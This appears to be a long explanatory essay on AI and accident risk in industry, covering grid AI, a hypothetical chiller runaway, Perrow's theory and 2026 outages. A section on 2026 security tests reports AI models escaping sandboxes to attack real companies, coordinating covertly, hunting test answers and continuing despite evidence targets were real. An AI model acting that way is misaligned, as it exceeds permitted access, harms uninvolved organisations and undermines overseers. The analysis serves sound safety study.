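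California's grid operator uses several AI agents to help manage outages, with human operators keeping final authority, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account by the software vendor OATI. For each request to take equipment out of service, the software picks out the relevant procedures from hundreds of documents, as Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* explains. Staff may have 200 requests to evaluate. Not long ago, NREL, an American government laboratory, described its own study as the first research effort to apply language models to control-room decisions. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is now paying for AI tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

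Most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why, according to an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). Investigators at Chernobyl could reconstruct the last minutes before the explosion from instrument records. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and found risk in a "growing dependency".

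*GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, White and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained to predict sensor readings at a working drinking water treatment plant. The models did not control the pumps or valves. The data changed with the seasons, and a model that kept learning predicted better than one that stayed fixed. Continued learning complicates safety testing, because the model changes after engineers have tested it.

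The owner of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, has installed a language-model tool there that searches technical documents. The tool does not operate the reactor. Staff read what it finds and decide what to do.

None of these operators describes letting an AI agent rewrite its control software. But in *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect people to have fewer chances to intervene as AI replaces staff. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with.

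### How a single AI controller can fail

A learned controller is least reliable in conditions its training did not cover. In a country with little snow, for example, the training data for a solar forecast may include few days when the sky was clear but snow covered the panels. On such a morning the forecast could be far too high, leaving the control room with too little reserve. Evonik's engineers acknowledge that plant records capture only a fraction of possible states, so they trained their models on more than a million simulated states, which helps with the rare ones they thought to simulate.

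A controller can also act on a faulty sensor. In a hypothetical case from CSET, a windstorm disturbs the sensors at a chemical plant, and the software keeps reporting that it is safe to leave the exhaust vents open while managers start an unscheduled production run. Chlorine then drifts towards the city centre. A similar fault contributed to a disaster that didn't involve AI, at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. A level instrument showed the liquid in a distillation tower falling while the tower was overfilling, and the explosion that followed killed 15 workers. AI could handle such faults better than a simple controller, since a model that reads a hundred sensors can detect when one reading is inconsistent with the rest. But it could make accidents more likely if operators stop checking for themselves. CISA and its partners advise training staff to check AI output against other evidence,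 including their own senses.

A controller with accurate sensors can still cause an accident if its objective is wrong. The reinforcement-learning expert Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute helped develop the Yokkaichi system, says the key is how engineers design the reward function, the formula that produces the score. Anything they leave out of the formula has no effect on the controller's score. CSET imagines software that earns a power company large profits in a heatwave by constantly raising and lowering the output of its turbines. The formula includes electricity prices but not wear on the turbines, and in the fifth week dozens of them fail and the grid goes down.

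Language models add the risk of wrong instructions that sound as confident as correct ones. If a technician about to open a pipe asks which valve isolates it, the model might answer 214 instead of 241. A technician who trusts that answer will open a pipe that is still under pressure. Most language models also include some randomness, so a correct answer in testing does not guarantee the same answer during operation. CISA and its partners conclude that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants. Pointing staff to the original procedure, as the Californian software does, is safer because they can read it themselves, though they will not see a relevant document that the software has missed.

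The people who are supposed to take over can also fail. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over is the hardest part, and operators get less and less practice at it. They also have to watch a system that almost never fails, and people cannot stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a screen where nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator.

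Yokkaichi shows how easily staff can lose the skill to take over from an AI. The operators say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if anything goes wrong. But before the AI, staff had to adjust the two valves by hand roughly 35,000 times a year, because the older automation could not do it. After four years with the AI, a new recruit may never have done this for a full shift.

In 2021 CSET sorted AI failures into three groups. Robustness failures come from abnormal or unexpected inputs, such as the snow and the broken sensors. In specification failures, such as the one with the turbines, the system pursues something slightly different from what its designers meant. In assurance failures, such as the one with the out-of-practice operator, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides risks more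 broadly into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and treats accidents as something that makes all three worse. CSET's scheme is more useful for a single controller in a single plant because each group of failures needs a different kind of repair.

### A reactor with too little cooling

Suppose the tank with the water jacket is in a chemical factory near a town. Two chillers cool the jacket water. The liquid in the tank begins to decompose into a toxic gas at about 100°C.

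Reactions often double in speed with every 10°C. If this one gives off 100 units of heat at 70°C, it gives off 200 at 80°C. The jacket's cooling power depends on the difference in temperature between the tank and the water. With the water at 20°C, the same 10°C rise increases it by only a fifth. Above a certain temperature, the reaction therefore produces more heat than the jacket can remove, even with the valve fully open. This point of no return is the temperature T at which

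100 × 2^((T − 70)/10) = C × (T − 20)/50

where C is the most heat the jacket can remove at 70°C. With both chillers running, C is 200 units and the point of no return is about 83°C. With one chiller, C is 120 units and the point is just under 74°C.

The company installs a learned controller to save electricity. Its score rewards low consumption and penalises any departure from 70°C, but gives no credit for keeping spare cooling capacity. Both chillers were always running in the plant's records, so the simulator built from those records never produces a runaway reaction, and the controller learns that one chiller is enough. A hazard review should be the first barrier to the accident, since any chemical engineer would ask what the second chiller is for. Nobody holds one because managers have classed the project as an energy-saving software update.

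For six weeks in winter, operators approve each recommendation. Their judgement is the second barrier, but they see no reason to object because the temperature stays at 70°C and they have no display of spare cooling.

In the first month of closed-loop control, the chillers use 30% less electricity with no change in output or quality, and head office congratulates the plant. The third barrier is the set of rules that limits the controller. Engineers have restricted its settings to 68–72°C, but no rule requires it to keep both chillers on.

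Twice in spring, on warm afternoons, the tank reaches 73°C, within a degree of thermal runaway, and then cools. A review of near misses, the fourth barrier, should reveal both events, but the software logs them as successful corrections.

One night in July, a faulty heater sends in warm feed, which raises the tank's temperature to 75°C. The controller opens the cooling valve fully and starts the second chiller, which needs 20 minutes to take effect. If the reaction would heat an uncooled tank by 2°C a minute at 70°C, the temperature takes about ten minutes to climb from 75°C to 80°C and only six more to reach 100°C.

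The alarm sounds at 80°C, which was sensible when the point of no return was 83°C but is now too late. The operator, who is the fifth barrier, has not run the tank by hand since winter and starts by checking whether the valve has stuck. Someone used to running it by hand might have noticed ten minutes earlier that the valve was fully open and the temperature was still rising.

At 82°C the shutdown system, the sixth barrier, works as designed: it stops the feed and calls for full cooling. But the liquid already in the tank is producing 230 units of heat, and the one chiller still running can remove only 149 at that temperature. Two could remove 248. The alarm, the operator and the shutdown system all depended on the chiller that the AI had switched off, so multiplying their separate chances of failure would badly understate the risk.

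Above 100°C, gas builds up and the relief valve opens to keep the tank from bursting. The gas then flows to a scrubber, the seventh barrier, which is too small for a runaway reaction, as the one at Bhopal was. After that, only a prompt siren and the distance to the nearest houses protect the town. If the tank holds five tonnes, the release will be much smaller than the 28 or more tonnes that escaped at Bhopal. An accident would probably kill as many people as Bhopal did only if the factory stored far more toxic material and had crowded housing at its fence.

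Some of ENEOS's precautions might have prevented this accident. Its engineers gave the model more training when they found its behaviour hard to explain, and its operators reviewed the recommendations for six months. Engineers had set the old alarms and interlocks for a plant with two chillers running, so keeping them would not have been enough. A rule that the second chiller must stay on would have prevented the accident, though the company would have lost most of the saving.

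## Failures that spread through shared software and connected systems

In the chemical factory with two chillers, an engineer who looked for the link between the barriers could have found it. But the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems have so many hidden links that nobody will find them all, and will have serious accidents however carefully people run them.

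### Perrow's two axes

Perrow classifies systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are linear if a fault passes from one part to the next in an order the operators expect, as on an assembly line. They are complex if a fault can reach a distant part by a route nobody planned, such as a pipe shared by two unrelated machines, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. Coupling is tight if parts affect one another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene.

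Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, give examples of each combination. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can teach if a professor is ill. Railways are tightly coupled but mostly linear, and most manufacturing is loosely coupled and fairly linear. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow expects such plants to have accidents in which several small failures interact. He calls these "normal accidents" because they follow from the design of the system, though they may be very rare.

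Perrow also thought that reorganising the staff would not solve the problem. When a nuclear plant is in trouble, its operators must be free to investigate and improvise because its parts interact in complex ways, but they must also carry out a fixed drill at once because those parts are tightly coupled.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about which he wrote a paper for the presidential commission investigating it. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, workers were trying to clear a blocked filter in the water system that carried heat away from the reactor. Some water probably leaked into the air lines that controlled the valves, and the main feedwater pumps stopped. Emergency pumps started within seconds, but no water got through because staff had closed two valves for a test two days earlier and not reopened them. A maintenance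 tag covered one of the lights that would have shown the valves were closed.

With little to remove its heat, the water around the core expanded and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed after a few seconds, but it stuck open. The light on the control panel went out anyway, because it showed only whether the valve had received the command to close. The operators thought this meant the valve had closed.

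Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Other pumps had automatically begun to inject more, but the operators cut them back because a gauge showed water rising in a tank connected to the cooling loop, and they had been trained never to let that tank fill up. The water was rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing it into the tank, and no instrument measured the water level over the core. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. About half the core eventually melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

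Several of these faults were in safety equipment. Perrow concluded that adding a safety device does not always make a complex plant safer, because the device can itself fail or mislead the operators, and managers may use the extra margin to run the plant harder. One of his cases is Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. Late in the design, its builders added metal plates at the bottom of the vessel to keep melted fuel from collecting there. In 1966 one of the plates came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

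Perrow attributed both Bhopal and Chernobyl to preventable management failures, so he did not count them as normal accidents. Bianchi and colleagues read him differently and write that Chernobyl unfolded "very much in the way Perrow had outlined". Perrow's view of Bhopal is hard to dispute, since the company had switched off the refrigeration and let the flare fall out of use. Chernobyl is less clear, because the xenon, the steam and the graphite tips of the control rods interacted within seconds and in a way the crew could not have foreseen. That fits both of Perrow's axes, complex interaction and tight coupling. But engineers had found the rod flaw three years earlier, so the interaction was unforeseeable only to the people in the control room.

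### Can good organisations avoid normal accidents?

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous, complicated work with very few serious accidents. Their cases in the 1980s included American aircraft carriers and the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control centres. They found that officers on a carrier command by rank in quiet periods, but that when many aircraft are landing, decisions pass to whoever knows the job best, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. If they are right, an organisation can switch between following fixed procedures and improvising, which Perrow thought it could not do.

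Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, but Sagan found a long series of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory was the more convincing. An organisation that has partly been lucky can look highly reliable from outside.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues argue that both sides confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system made of reliable parts can still be dangerous if the specification is wrong. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown and cut the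 engines too early. No part had broken, and a second copy of the software would have made the same error. Leveson thinks Perrow was too pessimistic because he treated duplicate equipment as the main defence, when engineers can often design out dangerous interactions.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, raised a more direct objection in 2001. He asked whether Three Mile Island was itself a normal accident, and concluded that management had missed plain warnings. In 1977 the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was at low power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn other operators, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

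Hopkins's objection badly weakens the claim that such accidents are unavoidable. Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so a long period without an accident cannot refute it, but his axes are still useful for deciding where to look for risks. The Berkeley group's findings may transfer poorly to AI, because carrier crews repeat operations they know well, while an AI supplier can replace its model every few months with one that behaves differently.

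### Where AI falls on the two axes

Bianchi and colleagues classed the AI of their day as complex but loosely coupled. Large neural networks are unpredictable and have no internal checkpoints, whereas older translation software worked in separate stages, and engineers could check the output of each. Coupling was still loose because few products passed one model's output to another, but Bianchi and colleagues expected it to tighten.

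Bianchi and colleagues added two properties that Perrow's scheme lacks. AI is easily available, so it can fail in many places at once, whereas few organisations can build a reactor. It is also incomplete, meaning that developers release it once it works often enough. They expected no fatal risks "any time soon", but they called a normal accident with AI only a matter of time. Their description of coupling is out of date because AI agents now act on other systems. In Honeywell's trial at Ruwais, agents take some actions in a petrochemical control room.

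One suggested remedy for a self-driving car that takes spoken orders is a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. This loosens the coupling by adding a pause between the order and the action. But it helps only if the user can judge what they are approving, and in a complex system the consequences may appear somewhere they are not looking.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, describes how AI agents could make an outage worse. Some companies want agents to respond first when a computer service breaks down, repairing it if they can and calling a person if they cannot. Hochstein accepts that this will often work, because a controller must be complex to handle many different situations and agents are complex enough. He worries about the rare fault that an agent misunderstands and keeps trying to fix. By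 the time people step in, they face the original fault, the effects of several failed repairs and an agent that may still be undoing their work.

Hochstein's forecast is about websites and cloud services. The same thing could happen in an industrial plant, where the consequences would be worse because a failed repair might open a valve. Hochstein draws on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents got around security controls to complete their task. He writes that people can usually predict what a reasonable colleague will do, but a colleague who did what the agents did would seem unreasonable.

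### One fault at many sites

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several barriers or several sites at once. Suppose a plant has three barriers and each fails on one occasion in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million occasions. Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a shared power supply. The chance of losing all of them is then at least

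0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher. Adding a fourth barrier on the same power supply would hardly improve it. Engineers call the 5% the beta factor, and it often matters more than the quality of the individual barriers.

The calculation is similar for separate sites. If 500 waterworks each use different dosing software that fails once a century on average, about five fail every year, usually at different times, and neighbouring works can send tankers. If all 500 run the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still five a year, but all the failures happen on one day after a century without trouble, and no works can help another. The second pattern is the one that could produce a disaster, and the long quiet period would make the software look safe.

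The likelihood of the second pattern depends on what the sites share. Copies of one model have the same gaps in their training, but they fail together only if they encounter the same unusual conditions, such as a nationwide cold snap. Sites that rely on one company's cloud service all lose it at once if it goes down, even if their local conditions differ. A faulty update can also reach every site at once, unless the supplier sends it to a few sites first.

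Wooldridge's example of a deadly update to self-driving cars is a failure of this kind. The number of deaths would be roughly the number of cars on the road, times the deaths per hour of driving, times the hours until the company stops the cars. If 100,000 cars had a fault that killed one person for every 2,000 hours of driving, more than a thousand times the rate for an average American driver, 50 people would die every hour. If the company needed three hours to connect the crashes and halt the fleet, about 150 people would die. Reaching 1,000 deaths in that time would take nearly 670,000 cars on the road at once, far more than any driverless taxi fleet has.

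If the company sent the update to 1% of the cars first, one or two people would die in the same three hours. A less obvious fault could be harder to stop. If it made the cars ten times as dangerous as human drivers, a fleet of 100,000 driving around the clock would kill about nine people a day, or 1,000 in about four months. Someone should notice the pattern in the crash statistics well before then.

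The largest bad update so far, which did not involve an AI error, came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to its software on Windows computers. The file used 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because earlier files had not used the last field. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and many crashed again on every restart, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

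Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some American emergency call centres lost service. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. That is about a twentieth of the $100 billion an accident would have to cost to be comparable with Chernobyl. The failure affected under 1% of Windows computers, but it did so much damage because large organisations with essential services had bought the same product. CrowdStrike released its main software in stages but sent configuration files to every customer at once, a practice it changed afterwards.

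### The outages of November 2026

Several large services failed within about a week in November 2026, and many people suspected AI. AI played a part in some of the failures, but no investigation has found that a wrong decision by an AI system caused any of them.

The link to AI is closest for the banks. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the same week, as did an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linking the NSA outage and the "banking outages" to botched patches. A patch is a small software change that closes a security flaw. AI models now find such flaws very quickly, and companies hurry to close them before attackers can use similar models to exploit them. Bank of America had hired 1,000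 contractors to do this work, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff.

Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". This is an example of what Perrow called complex interaction, and it is also why a confirmation screen is a weak safeguard. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying flaws. He thinks the disruption is worth it and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs.

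The evidence about the banks comes through politicians and the press, and a spokesperson's remark is weaker evidence than a technical report. If the account is correct, AI can raise the rate of accidents even when it doesn't control anything, because it forces people to change their systems faster than they can test them. The same pressure would be more dangerous in operational technology, where a bad patch might disable a controller or an alarm.

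The ground stop of 13 November at first looked more likely to involve AI. Three days earlier, the FAA had announced that it was extending an AI tool called SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, explains that SMART combines about 200 streams of data to predict congestion and suggest schedules. Local managers decide whether to follow the suggestions, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the tool until it answered questions about testing and training. The November announcement did not address those questions.

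On the evening of the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said there was "no possible way" SMART could have contributed. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports his reason: the tool is not connected to the two main systems controllers use to track aircraft. Duffy was defending his own department's project before anyone knew the cause, but the later findings support him.

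FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that the trouble began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), technicians had failed to install a new router, a device that directs network traffic, on 21 October. They tried again on 13 November, and a technician "ultimately forced it through" although the router would not configure properly. Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel* reports that the technician did not know the fibre-optic line had a fault. The installation flooded a backup copper line with messages, and the flood spread through the network. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres, at times on both the main and backup lines.

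Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A second router, in Amarillo, Texas, was also malfunctioning, and the network stabilized once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked both sites. The FAA then switched off the function responsible on more than 60 other routers of the same make.

The parties still disagree about who is to blame. L3Harris says two types of router were incompatible and has asked the manufacturer to change the software. The manufacturer says its device worked as the installer had configured it. Duffy blamed the configuration and poor monitoring when he testified on 2 December, and admitted that his department had not supervised the contractor closely enough. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports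 that the department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. In none of these accounts did AI contribute to the failure.

The stop lasted more than four hours, the longest since September 2001. The FAA at first counted about 12,462 cancelled flights and cautioned that the stop had not directly caused all of them, while Gulf News gives more than 16,000. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began. Controllers could keep other aircraft on the ground while these landed, so the system, unlike the reactor at Chernobyl, had a safe state and enough time to reach it. The controllers' part in this seems to fit what the Berkeley researchers found, but the network did less well because a backup line spread the fault.

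The Microsoft outage had begun a day earlier, on 12 November. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, until the afternoon of 13 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The first explanation was a problem with a network upgrade. A few days later, Microsoft blamed a hidden software defect. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces the defect to an update in July.

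Microsoft issued its final account, *Post Incident Report* (2026), on 20 November. The defect was in a configuration of Windows that only the company's email service used, and it made servers stop responding under heavy load. On 12 November some servers were out for planned maintenance, traffic from another Microsoft service had moved onto the email gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its systems could normally have handled all three together. When the first servers stopped responding, the service automatically sent their traffic elsewhere. This safeguard works well when one server breaks, but it can spread the failure if the other servers have the same defect and are already busy.

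The best-documented injuries of that week happened at a hotel in Brühl, near Cologne, on 13 November. Sharma (2026), in *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage turned a hotel pool fault*, reports that an automatic dosing system put far too much chlorine into the pool. A safety system detected the fault and sent an alarm by email, but the hotel's email was down. The staff learned of the problem when guests had trouble breathing. Fifteen people needed medical assessment, most of them for irritated airways. Four went to hospital, and one stayed for observation.

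No AI was involved. Microsoft described its outage as unrelated to "cyber or AI / agents", and nothing suggests that the dosing system used AI. The claim that the outage stopped the warning comes from the theme park that owns the hotel. This account reflects poorly on the park, since a bell beside the pool would not have needed the internet. The accident was tiny compared with Bhopal, but the siren there also failed to warn people while the gas was spreading. In Brühl the alarm depended on a server that the hotel did not run and that had nothing to do with chlorine. A hazard review that covered only the pool equipment might well have missed this dependence. If more plants send their alarms through a cloud service, or use a cloud-based AI model to pick out the important ones, an outage could disable this safeguard at many sites at once.

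### When data centres leave the grid together

AI can also endanger the power grid by using so much electricity. A grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. If a large amount of demand disappears, generators briefly produce too much, and the frequency and voltage rise. If either goes too high, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which can leave the grid with too little power. Data centres did not cause the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, but it too came after rising voltage made generators disconnect one after another.

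On the evening of 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, which caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 60 data centres switched to their own batteries and generators, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Many centres had equipment that, after three dips within a minute, stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

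Each data centre was protecting its own computers, and the equipment worked as designed. The danger came from so many centres having similar settings. This was a common-cause failure in which no part broke, much as one would expect from Leveson's argument. The grid coped that evening. Frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz, but voltage rose enough that operators had to lower it.

The margin may be smaller in Texas, which has its own grid. The grid's operator calculated in 2025 that a sudden loss of more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand could push the frequency above 60.4 hertz, close to the level at which generators begin to disconnect. Companies are building AI campuses that will each draw 1,000 megawatts or more, so three with the same settings could exceed that limit if they disconnected together.

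The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published a review of the Virginia event in January 2025. It advised grid operators to find out how data centres respond to voltage dips and to limit how fast large loads reconnect, since the sudden return of 1,500 megawatts would also be a hazard. In September 2025 it issued a formal alert recommending that utilities study large loads more thoroughly before connecting them. Changing the settings so that data centres stay connected through short dips would remove most of the danger. But their owners have a reason to resist, because this would expose expensive computers to unstable power to protect everyone else's supply.

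## Accidents caused by testing and by hurried release

The safety test that destroyed the reactor at Chernobyl ran with part of the automatic protection switched off. The planners had treated it as a test of electrical equipment, so nobody had properly reviewed what it might do to the nuclear reaction.

A test is dangerous when it involves a live hazard, someone has disabled protection to run it, and people are wrong about what is connected to what. Engineers often have to disable protection, because they cannot find out what a system does on its own while something else keeps correcting it. Safety then depends on isolating the test.

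### The security tests of 2026

Before releasing a model, AI companies measure how well it can break into computers. In a typical exercise, testers invent a company, hide a short piece of text, called a flag, on its network and tell the model to retrieve it. They switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for hacking, because the filters would hide what it can do. The model is supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

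In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. All three began in test environments that an outside company, Irregular, had built. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have access, and neither company knew.

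In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Within about an hour the package had run on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company, and the model used what it collected there to enter that company's database. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

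Six of the 141,000 runs in the first search ended in a real break-in, or about one in 23,500. Companies run these exercises many thousands of times, so even a rate that low produces incidents. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic at first said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models' written reasoning treated the real internet as part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it should not have relied on the models' own account of what they believed. Its researchers had rerun parts of the tests with clearer signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop looked like luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic now says the models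 interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to do harm to finish a task.

In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would take such an action against a real company.

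OpenAI's incident, which Hinton compared to Three Mile Island, was larger. The models found previously unknown flaws in the sandbox, rather than an opening left by mistake. Agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another and shared what they found. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

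The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Most agents already had an answer that OpenAI's marking software would have accepted, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to stop them. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same activity, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI calculates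 that the current version of the monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Meta and Google had incidents too. During a test by Irregular, a Meta model exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model altered that company's internal systems. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the model stopped once it determined the companies were real, that it did no damage, and that this was not misalignment. Google may be right, but Anthropic said much the same in July, before it reran its tests.

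Irregular had tested the models of all three companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available". This was a common-cause failure, which the company says it has fixed. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also lists OpenAI among the companies whose models broke out during Irregular's tests, but the Hugging Face intrusion began in OpenAI's own test environment.

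### What would have had to differ for people to be hurt

Nobody reported an injury from any of these tests. The systems the models reached stored data and ran software, and none of the companies mentioned industrial equipment in their accounts.

That was partly chance, because the models went wherever their search for a flag led, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the one scanning 9,000 targets would have skipped a waterworks. But getting into a waterworks would not have been enough to cause harm. A model looking for hidden text would have had no reason to operate a pump, and copying files would not have poisoned anyone. Deleting files might have done harm if they included alarm limits or a dosing schedule.

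A different exercise could lead to physical harm more directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models on a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, where the goal is to disrupt the equipment. If testers gave such an exercise the name of a real utility and left the internet connected, as happened with Opus 4.7, the model would be trying to cause physical damage, and it might treat every sign of success as part of the simulation.

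An accident would still have to get past the plant's own barriers, at least those not connected to the control network, and a death toll like Bhopal's would again require a large stock of toxic material beside crowded housing. A hospital or emergency call centre is much more likely to lose its computers for some hours, and people could die from that as well.

AI agents are gaining easier access to physical equipment. Anthropic is previewing a shared standard for agents that operate physical devices, starting with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers.

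### Uber's test car and OpenAI's flipped sign

Uber was testing its self-driving software in a Volvo on public streets in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each time discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict in time that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crossings.

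The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but was designed to wait one second before responding. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard, and it relied on the person in the driver's seat to deal with real emergencies. It had also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

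Uber had replaced an automatic safeguard with the kind of human monitor that Bainbridge considered unreliable. The operator was watching a television show on her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The company had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the footage. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

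In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues described an experiment at OpenAI that went wrong. They were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model received the highest reward for the text people liked least. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit writing, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when the training had finished. The raters had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving raters something like the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop the line.

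The result was harmless because the model produced only text. A plant controller with a reversed reward would probably fail in the simulator within minutes, before anyone connected it to real equipment. Engineers have more reason to worry about a reward that is slightly wrong, such as one that gives no credit for keeping a second chiller running.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

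NASA had years of warning before it lost the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. The designers assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated that the ring could withstand more erosion, noted that a second ring behind it served as a backup, and approved further flights.

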